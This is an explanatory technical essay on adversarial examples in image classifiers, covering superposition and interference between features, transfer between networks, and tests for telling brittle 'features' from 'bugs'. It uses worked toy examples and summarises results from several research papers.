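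An attacker with a budget of 0.2, a tenth of the image's length, can change all 2,000 features by about 0.0045 each, choosing every sign so that the overlaps push one feature's reading up. This raises the reading by 2,000 × 0.0045 × 0.05, or about 0.45, far above the threshold. Using the whole budget on that feature directly would raise its reading by only 0.2.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, observed this effect in small networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. With perturbations limited to a tenth of the average input's length, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable as superposition formed, and the vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension. This weakness need not come from overfitting, because the best network for reconstructing rare features may use superposition even with unlimited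 data. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

### Five classes on a pentagon

A network with five classes and two dimensions is small enough to work by hand. The "image" has five inputs, each of which is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. The network compresses the inputs into two dimensions and computes five scores from them. Two dimensions can't hold five directions at right angles, so suppose the network spaces them evenly, like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring classes then overlap by 0.31 and the others by −0.81. The score for class 2 is

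s₂ = x₂ + 0.31·(x₁ + x₃) − 0.81·(x₄ + x₅)

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derive the best attack on a linear network of this kind. Under an L2 budget, the attack that most improves the target class's score relative to the source class's changes each input in proportion to

v_i · (w_t − w_s)

where v_i is the direction of input i, and w_t and w_s are the directions along which the network reads the target and the source. On the pentagon, an attack from class 1 to class 2 looks like this:

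| Input | Overlap with class 2 | Overlap with class 1 | Change (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.00 | −0.69 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.12 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −1.12 |

The attack changes inputs 3 and 5 the most, although neither is relevant to the choice between class 1 and class 2. Together they produce 72% of the shift in the scores.

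For an image with evidence (0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3), the network gives class 1 a score of 0.60 and class 2 a score of 0.19. With an L2 budget of 0.28, the attacker can change the evidence to (0.80, 0.40, 0.47, 0.30, 0.13). Class 1 now scores 0.34 and class 2 scores 0.44, so the network predicts class 2, even though class 1 still has by far the most evidence and class 2 has only the third most. If the attacker had used the same budget to change only inputs 1 and 2, class 1 would still have scored 0.14 higher than class 2.

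With five dimensions, each score could equal its own input. The network would then answer "2" only if class 2 had the most evidence, so the answer would be correct.

### Tests in small networks

Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on tasks like this one, with several pieces of evidence per class, and attacked them with PGD. They compared the resulting perturbations with the predicted ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with 0 for random directions.

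This match is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks, because the predicted direction and the PGD direction would agree in a linear network even without superposition. In a linear network, the predicted direction is the gradient of the target's lead over the source, and PGD follows gradients. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the formula alone doesn't establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

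Better evidence comes from experiments in which Stevinson and colleagues changed the amount of superposition. When every class had its own dimension, the network learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks changed the network's answer while leaving the correct answer the same.

Stevinson and colleagues also kept the number of dimensions at two and added classes. Accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 75.8% with four, 31.0% with six and 11.1% with eight. Some of this fall may have a simpler cause than interference, because with more classes the runner-up tends to have almost as much evidence as the winning class. In a third experiment, which avoids that problem, they forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs.

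The evidence in this task is never faint or brittle, so these networks have no non-robust features of the kind Ilyas and colleagues described. Interference alone can therefore make a network vulnerable.

### Transfer from shared geometry

An attack on one network may have no effect on another that arranges the same classes around the pentagon in a different order. Suppose the second network uses the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4 instead of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The altered image from the earlier example doesn't change its scores, because the effects of the changes cancel exactly. If the second network uses the same order, the attack works equally well on both, even if one pentagon is a rotated copy of the other. Stevinson and colleagues prove this in general for rotations and reflections, which leave all the overlaps unchanged.

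The training data can determine the order. Elhage and colleagues had suggested in 2022 that adversarial examples might transfer because correlations between features shape how a network arranges them. Stevinson and colleagues tested this with three kinds of data, comparing 45 pairs of independently trained networks for each:

- When the evidence for each class appeared independently, the networks arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred.
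- When classes came in pairs whose evidence appeared together, the arrangements were somewhat more alike, and 33% transferred.
- When the classes formed a ring and neighbours often appeared together, nearly all networks learned the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

Ilyas and colleagues attributed transfer to brittle features that two models learn from similar data. In these experiments, the models instead partly confuse the same classes. The data still cause the transfer, but the perturbation doesn't have to consist mainly of evidence for the target class.

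### Image classifiers

For real images, Stevinson and colleagues mostly used vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They inserted a narrow layer just before the final scores to control the number of dimensions available for the classes. Each class's direction is given by the weights that convert this layer's output into that class's score.

For each successful attack, they measured how much the perturbation pushed every class's score up or down, using the gradients of the scores. They then compared this pattern with the one that the overlaps between class directions predict, leaving out the source and target classes because the attack moves those by design. In one example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also suppressed "horse" and raised "ship". The results for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255 were:

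| Dimensions for ten classes | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predicted and actual pattern | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Average size of overlap between classes | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 57.6% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Accuracy under attack | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

The correlation also fell as the layer widened in two other designs, from 0.80 to 0.33 in a ResNet-50 and from 0.70 to 0.15 in an MLP-Mixer.

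With only two dimensions, a high correlation is almost unavoidable. All ten scores depend on the same two numbers, so an attack that moves these numbers from "truck" towards "car" has to move the other eight scores in a largely predictable way. The correlation shows that the classes interfere with each other, but not that interference makes the attack succeed.

Stevinson and colleagues take the last row of the table as a sign that vulnerability isn't just a side effect of a weaker network. Accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose and fell with ordinary accuracy, but accuracy under attack stayed low throughout. The same row is a problem for the superposition account, though. Giving every class its own dimension stopped all attacks in the toy task but made almost no difference here. The network with ten dimensions kept about 15% of its ordinary accuracy under attack, and the one with two dimensions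 kept 20%.

Overlaps between the final class directions therefore can't be the main reason the wider network is vulnerable. Interference between features in earlier layers might be, but those features have no known labels and are much harder to measure.

Stevinson and colleagues found the same pattern without a narrow layer. They increased weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, from 0.1 to 2.0. The number of dimensions holding 95% of the variation in the network's activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Regularisation might therefore make this weakness worse, whereas Tanay and Griffin found that a suitable amount prevents a tilted boundary.

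Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change, and they expect interference to matter most in networks that are short of capacity.

### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

Gorton and Lewis (2025) go further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, proposing that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. Their toy networks compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. They increased superposition by making the features rarer, and vulnerability rose with it, except for a dip where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs.

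They also tested the reverse direction and found that adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. Average interference in an ordinary network was about twice that in an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

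Nobody can count the features of a real image network directly, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and combines a few of them at a time to approximate a layer's activations. More superposition should make accurate reconstruction harder. They compared ResNet18s that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against attacks of different sizes. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

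Gorton and Lewis take this as evidence of less superposition and say they have no other hypothesis for it. Another possible explanation is that a robust network's activations vary mainly along a few dimensions, which would make them easier to rebuild whether or not the features overlap. Shi and colleagues also think that untested confounds limit what this measure can show.

PGD also raised the average number of active dictionary directions in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128. One would expect the PGD increase if the attack works by slightly changing many features at once. However, the autoencoder may need many directions to describe any activations that natural images don't produce, whatever their cause.

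Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can have the opposite effect. They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted "effective features" with the formula

F = e^H, where H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

and p_i is direction i's share of the total activation. Four directions with equal shares count as 4 effective features. If one has 70% and the others 10% each, they count as about 2.6.

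Adversarial training increased this count for simple tasks and wide networks, in some cases doubling it, but reduced it by up to 60% for harder tasks and narrow networks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the late layers gained up to four times as many. Bereska and colleagues conclude that robustness does not always require less superposition.

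The two ResNet results may be compatible, because harder tasks lowered the count and ImageNet is harder than CIFAR-10. The effective count also depends on how evenly a network uses its features, so a robust network could spread its activity over more of the same directions and raise its count without any increase in overlap. Neither measure shows how much interference an attacker can exploit.

### Which comes first?

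Even if adversarial training reduces superposition, the reduction may be a by-product. Elimadi (2026) argues in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves it with fewer features to pack together.

Elimadi tested this in a toy network like Gorton and Lewis's, with 30 strong features that can reach a value of 6 and 70 weak ones that never exceed 0.2. The strong features stand for robust ones and the weak features for non-robust ones. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity tested. An ordinary network kept all 100 features at two of these levels.

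The design makes this outcome very likely. The attack's budget was a tenth of the average input's length, which is roughly 1 with these settings. That is several times what an attacker needs to create or erase any weak feature. A network therefore gains almost nothing by trying to reconstruct such features under attack. The task also has no class labels, so "non-robust" means only "weak" here.

Elimadi's explanation still exposes a gap in the case for superposition. If adversarial training removes brittle features, superposition and vulnerability will both decrease even if only the brittle features caused the vulnerability. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to change the overlaps in a real network while keeping its features the same. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they have no way to do this, so they can't say how much superposition contributes. Shi and colleagues conclude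 that controlled examples link overlapping directions to vulnerability, but that nobody has established how common this mechanism is in deep networks.

### Real features in false combinations

Interference doesn't fit neatly into either of the two worlds Ilyas and colleagues described. In the pentagon example, every input the attacker changes is a real feature, so the attack isn't a pure bug. But most of its effect comes from features of other classes, which the network wrongly counts towards class 2. Stevinson and colleagues write that an attacker can activate features "in combinations natural data never produces".

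The closest match among the earlier cases is Goh's mixed feature, which combines a useful direction with a useless one. Similarly, the score for class 2 combines x₂, which is real evidence for that class, with a side effect of the lack of space. Under the 2019 definition, the whole score would count as one useful, non-robust feature. But unlike Goh's useless direction, the inputs that cause the side effect are useful for recognising other classes.

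Interference also may not have every property that people often associate with bugs. It comes from how the model stores its features, but it doesn't have to involve overfitting, and many models can share it. If they do, tests that rely on an ensemble would misclassify it as a feature.

The relabelled-dataset test might give a different result for each part of the perturbation. Suppose someone runs the test on the pentagon network with random targets, and the new model is a linear classifier that can weight every input separately. Averaged over all source classes, an attack aimed at class 2 raises input 2 the most, raises its two neighbours about a third as much, and lowers the other two inputs. The new classifier would learn roughly the same scores as the original network and do well on natural images. The perturbations would pass the test, but only through the kind of leakage Goh measured,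 because input 2 is itself a robust feature.

Now suppose the attacker leaves the source and target inputs alone, and uses only interference. The images labelled "2" then have, on average, more evidence for classes 1 and 3 than the other images, and no extra evidence for class 2. The new classifier would learn to answer "2" when it sees a natural image of class 1 or 3, and would almost never be right. Pure interference would fail the test even though it consists entirely of real features. (A new network with a two-dimensional layer of its own might do better, if it happened to learn the same pentagon.)

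With fixed targets, even the full perturbation would probably fail, because each image's visible evidence for its true class is much larger than what the attack adds. So this toy case can't reproduce the above-chance accuracy that Ilyas and colleagues obtained with fixed targets. That result probably requires perturbations that also contain brittle features of the target class.

Gorton and Lewis suggest that the 2019 result occurs because adversarial perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. They didn't test this explanation, and none of the other superposition papers discussed here reports a relabelled-dataset test either. A network with thousands of overlapping features may behave differently from one whose features are arranged in a pentagon. Researchers could check by running the test with perturbations from vision transformers with narrow and wide final layers,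 to see whether a new network learns less from the narrow models' perturbations.

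## Tests for telling a bug from a feature, and where each fails

An attack on the pentagon network that uses only interference can look like a feature in a transfer test and like a bug in the relabelled-dataset test. Both tests work correctly, but they measure different things. The other three tests researchers have used also differ in what they measure.

| Test | Sense of "bug" it measures | Judges | Assumes |
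|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to an ensemble | Peculiar to one trained model | One image | Separately trained networks share useful features but not defects |
| Relabelled-dataset test | Carries no predictive signal | A whole set | A new network can learn any signal present, and does not get it from visible features |
| Survival under random image changes | Carries no predictive signal, indirectly | One image | The attacked network trained with the same changes, and is about equally confident in all the images compared |
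| Loss sharpness | Caused by training, indirectly | One image | Equal confidence and equal scale of the weights |
| Usefulness across paradigms | Useful under only one paradigm | A whole set | Every paradigm had a fair chance to learn the pattern |

Only the relabelled-dataset test measures predictive signal directly, but it doesn't work on a single image. The evidence for the two tests that are easiest to run, random changes and sharpness, depends on transfer too, because Crawford and colleagues tried them on examples they had picked or built not to transfer. If these two tests and the transfer test agree about an image, that counts as less than three independent confirmations.

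### A pattern that only one architecture learns

The first hard case is a pattern that does predict the label, but that only one kind of network picks up. Waseda and colleagues came close to this case with another version of their attack that pushes two networks towards different classes at once. This time the networks were a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. They again trained new networks on the altered images, using the target classes for either the ResNet-18 or the VGG-16 as labels, and measured accuracy on ordinary test images.

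| Labels | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets for the ResNet-18 | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| Targets for the VGG-16 | 10.2% | 71.0% |

A new ResNet-18 trained on the second set of labels was no more accurate than guessing, but a new VGG-16 learned more from the same images and labels than either network learned from the first set. Anyone who had trained only the ResNet-18 might have called the perturbations bugs.

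The gap may be an accident. Accuracy this close to 10% can also mean that a training run failed, and on STL-10 the two figures in the second row were 53.7% and 56.0%. Even if the gap isn't an accident, results from one new network are not enough to conclude that the examples are bugs.

Transfer also depends on which networks are in the ensemble and which network the attacker uses to make the examples. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) reports transfer rates for all 306 ordered pairs of 18 ImageNet networks. Examples made on VGG-16 transferred well to Inception-v2, but examples made on Inception-v2 transferred poorly to VGG networks. Inception-v2 examples tested on VGG networks would therefore appear to be bugs much more often than VGG-16 examples tested on Inception-v2.

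Transfer can even change when the data and the architecture stay the same. Wiedeman and Wang (2021), in *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, trained pairs of networks on handwritten digits. Forcing the weights of the two networks apart had no effect on transfer, because their late layers still computed nearly the same features, up to a linear transformation. So Wiedeman and Wang added a penalty on that similarity, roughly

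−log(1 − R²)

where R² is the share of the variation in one network's features that a linear function of the other's can predict. An R² of 0.99 costs 4.6, and an R² of 0.6 costs 0.9. In one example, with each network's features compressed to a single number, the penalty lowered R² from 0.991 to 0.605.

Attacks transferred much less between two decorrelated networks than between two ordinary ones, although the difference shrank at larger attack budgets. With decorrelation, average accuracy on unperturbed digits rose from 94.5% to 95.4% for convolutional networks and fell from 98.2% to 96.2% for fully connected ones. A transfer test could therefore count the same attack as a feature between ordinary networks and a bug between decorrelated ones, even though the digits are the same and accuracy is almost the same. Wiedeman and Wang suspect that the decorrelated networks learned different non-robust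 features. They didn't run a relabelled-dataset test, which could have shown whether the attacks that stopped transferring still carried signal.

The random-change test handles this case better because it involves only the attacked network. If a VGG learned the pattern while training with flips and crops, an attack that uses it should still work after the image is flipped or cropped. The cross-paradigm test does worse unless every paradigm uses the same architecture, because a pattern that only VGGs learn could look like one that only supervised learning uses.

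### A defect that many models share

The opposite error is to mistake a defect that models share for a feature. The linear model of the black and white squares had memorised ten wrong labels, so a change of about 0.011 per pixel value flipped its answer. A second linear model trained on the same squares memorises the same wrong labels through the same patterns of noise, so the attack fools both. An ensemble of such models would therefore make a pure bug look like a feature.

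If the second model trains on different squares, it memorises patterns unrelated to the first model's. The attack then moves the second model's score by only about 0.02, and changing its answer takes a shift of about 1. Ensemble members should therefore train on separate sets of images when there are enough images to divide, although each member then learns from less data.

Training the networks on separate data won't reveal a defect that every network of one design shares. The ensemble must include other designs to detect it, but that makes the first hard case worse, so no choice of ensemble avoids both errors.

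The relabelled-dataset test is more reliable when models share defects. A memorised noise pattern or a quirk of the architecture doesn't help to classify new images, even if many models have it. The test can still fail if the test labels contain the same mistake as the training labels. Suppose annotators labelled every photograph with a certain faint watermark "ship" in both the training and test sets. The watermark would predict the label on held-out images and pass as a useful feature. A test set that other people collected separately, like the CIFAR-10.1 images that Ilyas and colleagues used as a check, gives some protection.

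### Mixtures

Most perturbations may combine a bug with a feature, and then even a correct account of the parts may not settle what to call the whole. In the earlier example with thirteen values, ordinary PGD lowered the attacked model's score by 1.6 through a useful value and by 0.9 through a useless one. A positive score meant "cat". Apply that same perturbation to three cats that start with different scores:

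| Starting score | Useful part alone | Useless part alone | Both parts | Fresh model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.8 (dog) | −0.1 (dog) | −1.7 (dog) | −0.8 (dog) |
| 1.2 | −0.4 (dog) | 0.3 (cat) | −1.3 (dog) | −0.4 (dog) |
| 2.0 | 0.4 (cat) | 1.1 (cat) | −0.5 (dog) | 0.4 (cat) |

For the first cat, either part of the perturbation alone would have been enough for the attack to succeed. For the second, only the useful part would have been enough alone, and the third required both. A transfer test would count two features and one bug, even though the perturbation is identical in all three rows and 64% of its effect comes from a real feature.

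Splitting a perturbation like this is easy in a linear model. In a real network, one could approximate the split by separating the part that lies along an ensemble's gradient from the rest, but any defect the ensemble shares would be counted as a feature.

### Signals too faint to see in one image

A perturbation can also carry a signal far too weak to explain why the attack worked. Suppose a measurement averages 0.5 for cats and −0.5 for dogs, and varies randomly by about 1 within each class. An attack works through a bug but happens to shift the measurement by 0.02 towards the target class. A guess at an altered image's target class based on this measurement would be right only 50.7% of the time.

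In a relabelled dataset of 50,000 such images with random targets, the average measurement differs by 0.04 between the two labels. This is about four times the difference that chance would typically produce, so a new network can learn which sign of the measurement goes with which label. The measurement is more strongly related to the class in natural images, where its sign alone gives the right class 69% of the time.

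The ensemble would hardly react to a shift of 0.02, so the transfer test would indicate a bug, while the relabelled-dataset test would indicate a feature. The transfer test better explains why the attack succeeded, but the relabelled dataset is better for showing what the perturbations contain. With fixed targets, accuracy would fall to 31% and the two tests would agree, because this signal is the kind of leakage that Goh measured.

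### Do transfer and learnability go together?

The choice between the transfer and learnability tests would hardly matter if they always agreed. The main evidence that they agree is a 2019 comparison of five architectures, in which the architectures that learned more from a ResNet-50's relabelled images were also easier to fool with its adversarial examples. At Nakkiran's suggestion, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the comparison with targeted attacks, counting only answers that matched the target, and found the same pattern.

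The hypothesis had predicted this result, which counts in its favour, but five points are weak evidence. Even if two quantities are unrelated, five architectures will have the same ranking on both one time in 120. If the measured correlation were 0.9, a standard 95% confidence interval for five independent points would run from about 0.1 to 0.99. The targeted version adds little evidence because it uses the same architectures.

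A correlation also doesn't establish the cause. A network built much like a ResNet-50 would probably both learn more from images generated with a ResNet-50 and share more of its defects. Those shared defects might account for part of the transfer and produce the same correlation. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* found that the decision boundaries of different models lie close together in arbitrary directions, not just adversarial ones. Models this similar should be fooled by many of the same changes, whether or not those changes contain useful features.

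Engstrom and colleagues added a sixth point, for Nakkiran's non-transferring examples. This point usefully varies the attack instead of the architecture, but Nakkiran designed his attack to lower both quantities.

Better support for the link comes from the kind of mistake that transferred attacks cause. If an attack merely damaged an image, a second network's errors should scatter over all the wrong classes. But the shared mistakes that Waseda and colleagues found remained common even with 100 types of aircraft, where errors in random directions would agree only about 1% of the time. So transferred perturbations do tend to carry something specific to a class, although networks with the same shared geometry would also make the same mistakes. (Waseda and colleagues also report a correlation above 0.99 between how often the second network was fooled and how often it made the same mistake. Since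 same mistakes made up most of the total, a high correlation was almost inevitable.)

In their experiment with the ResNet-18 and the VGG-16, the attack made each network predict its own separate target on over 90% of images, so the VGG-16 must have predicted the ResNet-18's target on fewer than 10%. Yet a new VGG-16 trained with the ResNet-18's targets as labels reached 53.9% accuracy, slightly more than a new ResNet-18. The perturbations contained plenty that a VGG could learn, even though they rarely made the original VGG predict those targets. A failure to transfer is therefore weak evidence that there was nothing to learn.

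### Why a new network can learn from perturbations

Theory helps to show what success in the relabelled-dataset test proves. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, study a network with one hidden layer and two classes, +1 and −1. Under their conditions, an earlier theorem guarantees that the trained network classifies a new image z by the sign of

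s(z) = Σ λ_n · y_n · (x_n · z)

where x_n are the training images, y_n their labels and λ_n positive weights. The score adds up how strongly z resembles each training image, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other.

The best attack on this rule adds ε·t·v to an image. Here t is the target class and v is the sum Σ λ_n y_n x_n rescaled to length 1. The perturbation may look like noise, but it is a weighted sum of the training images. Next, a new network trains on the altered images x_n + ε·t_n·v with their targets t_n as labels. By the same theorem, its score has the same sign as

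(weighted average of t_n · (x_n · z)) + ε · (v · z)

The target drops out of the second term because it appears in both the perturbation and the label, and t_n · t_n = 1. The new network therefore learns the same thing from every perturbation, whatever the target class. The first term comes from the visible pictures with their wrong labels, and its parts mostly cancel when the targets are random.

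For a test image that slightly resembles many training images, the first term is of order d/N and the second of order d/√N, where N is the number of images and d the number of values in each. With enough images, the second term outweighs the first, and it always has the same sign as the original network's score. Kumano and colleagues prove that the two networks then agree with probability at least 99.99%. The exceptions are inputs that closely resemble a few training images and hardly resemble the rest.

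The conditions are strict. Only the hidden layer is trained, its activation function is a leaky ReLU (which shrinks negative values instead of removing them), and training continues indefinitely in infinitely small steps. The training images must be so close to at right angles to each other that there can't be more images than values per image. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, the limit is 3,072, but CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The budget also has to shrink in proportion to 1/√N, which practical budgets do not. Kumano and colleagues name the simple model, the right angles and the small budget as their main limitations.

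Large networks can learn from perturbations. Using a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and L2 perturbations, Kumano and colleagues obtained 77.1% accuracy with random target labels and 42.8% with fixed ones. Attacks that changed only a few pixels still gave 54.9% and 16.8%, respectively.

But the main theorem explains only the weaker version of the test. With two classes and every label flipped, the first term no longer cancels and favours the wrong answer. If all images have the same length R and the same weight, the perturbations can outweigh this term only with a budget of at least about 0.8·R/√N. The theorem's conditions allow at most about 0.6·R/√N, so the new network would learn the flipped labels. Kumano and colleagues treat flipped labels separately, with the added assumption that ordinary classifiers concentrate on non-robust features. Above-chance accuracy with fixed targets, the result that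 most needs explaining, is therefore still supported mainly by experiments.

### Does success prove that the signal is in the data?

One experiment by Kumano and colleagues seems at first to undermine the test. They generated images of random noise, labelled them by coin toss, and trained a network on them. Nothing in such data can predict the label of a new image. They then made adversarial examples against this network from fresh noise and trained a second network on them. With 10,000 values per image and 10,000 adversarial examples, the second network predicted the original images' coin-toss labels with 99% accuracy, although it had never seen those images. Without the perturbations, its accuracy was about 50%.

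The perturbations had passed on what the first network had memorised. Learning from perturbations therefore shows that they carry what the first network learned, which can be signal or accident. Accuracy on new images distinguishes the two. No network could beat 50% on new coin-toss images, but Ilyas and colleagues measured accuracy on test photographs that neither network had trained on, so their result does show that the perturbations carry information about the data.

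Two alternative readings remain. One is that robust features leaked, which fixed targets guard against. The other is that the new network merely copies the first network. Engstrom and colleagues accept that description if it means copying features, since a network that copied poorly generalising features would also generalise poorly.

Even a clear success shows only that a set of perturbations contains brittle signal that some network could learn. Some attacks in the set may still have succeeded for other reasons, as the examples with mixtures and faint signals illustrate.

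A failed test is weaker evidence than a successful one. Kumano and colleagues also ran the few-pixel attack with random targets, starting from both real images and random noise.

| Dataset | Starting from real images | Starting from noise |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 10.5% | 26.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 54.9% | 9.9% |

On each dataset, accuracy was at chance from one starting point, real images or noise, and well above chance from the other. Kumano and colleagues suggest that a few pixels can't override a garment that fills much of the picture, and that noise is too unlike CIFAR-10's photographs for a network to learn anything that carries over. The comparison is imperfect because attacks on noise produce different perturbations from attacks on real images, but an accuracy of 10% may reflect the background more than the perturbation.

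### Two kinds or a continuum

Crawford and colleagues describe bugs and features as two types of weakness, but also expect adversarial examples to lie on a continuum. These views are compatible if bugs and features are causes and the examples are mixtures of the two. The different effects of SAM and adversarial training are decent evidence for at least two causes. The table of three cats shows why the examples need not fall into two groups.

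There is also no sharp boundary between the causes, because usefulness has degrees. Suppose a brittle pattern matches the label on 51% of natural images. It is a feature by the definition based on signal, but a test set of 10,000 images can barely distinguish 51% from 50%. Together, a thousand independent patterns of this strength would give the right class about 74% of the time. Whether an attack on them uses bugs or a feature then depends on whether we consider the patterns individually or as a group.

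Two clear peaks in the ensemble shift scores would not prove that the perturbations themselves fall into two groups. For example, an ensemble's lead for "cat" over "dog" might be 10 on natural cats and −10 on natural dogs. A perturbation that lowers the lead by 7 then scores about 0.16, and one that lowers it by 13 scores about 0.93. If perturbations lowered the lead by amounts spread evenly from 0 to 20, about a third would score below 0.16 and another third above 0.93, which would produce two peaks.

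It is therefore safer to use "bug" and "feature" for parts of a perturbation than for whole adversarial examples. The labels still work for whole examples at the extremes. Nakkiran's examples, for instance, can be called bugs for nearly all purposes without stating what percentage of the perturbation is a bug.

### Combining the tests

Transfer can sort single images but can't detect signal. The relabelled-dataset test detects signal but only in sets. Using the first to form the sets for the second would make up for part of each weakness:

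1. Attack the training images with a fixed budget, and keep the successful examples.
2. Score each one with a varied ensemble of ten or more networks, including several architectures and, if possible, members trained on separate data.
3. Form a low-scoring and a high-scoring set of equal size, with the same mix of source and target classes and similar confidence in the target. Equal size matters because a network learns less from fewer images.
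4. Run the relabelled-dataset test on both sets, with random and with fixed targets. Train several new networks of different architectures, and test them on images that no network in the experiment has seen.
5. As a control, replace each perturbation with random noise of the same size and keep the labels. The resulting accuracy shows how far a network can stray from 10% when the perturbations contain no signal.

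The two tests together allow four outcomes:

| | New networks learn the true classes | New networks stay at or below chance |
|---|---|---|
| **The ensemble's output shifts** | Feature | Shared defect, or interference between real features |
| **The ensemble's output hardly shifts** | Feature that few networks use, or a bug with some faint signal | Bug |

Low accuracy with random targets is the better evidence for bugs, and high accuracy with fixed targets is the better evidence for non-robust features.

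The random-change test is worth adding because it needs no further training, but only for comparing images with similar confidence. Sharpness adds little once confidence is equal, and usefulness across paradigms measures how general a feature is, which is a separate question. For a single image, one can defend at most a probability, based on how other images with similar scores behaved as a group.
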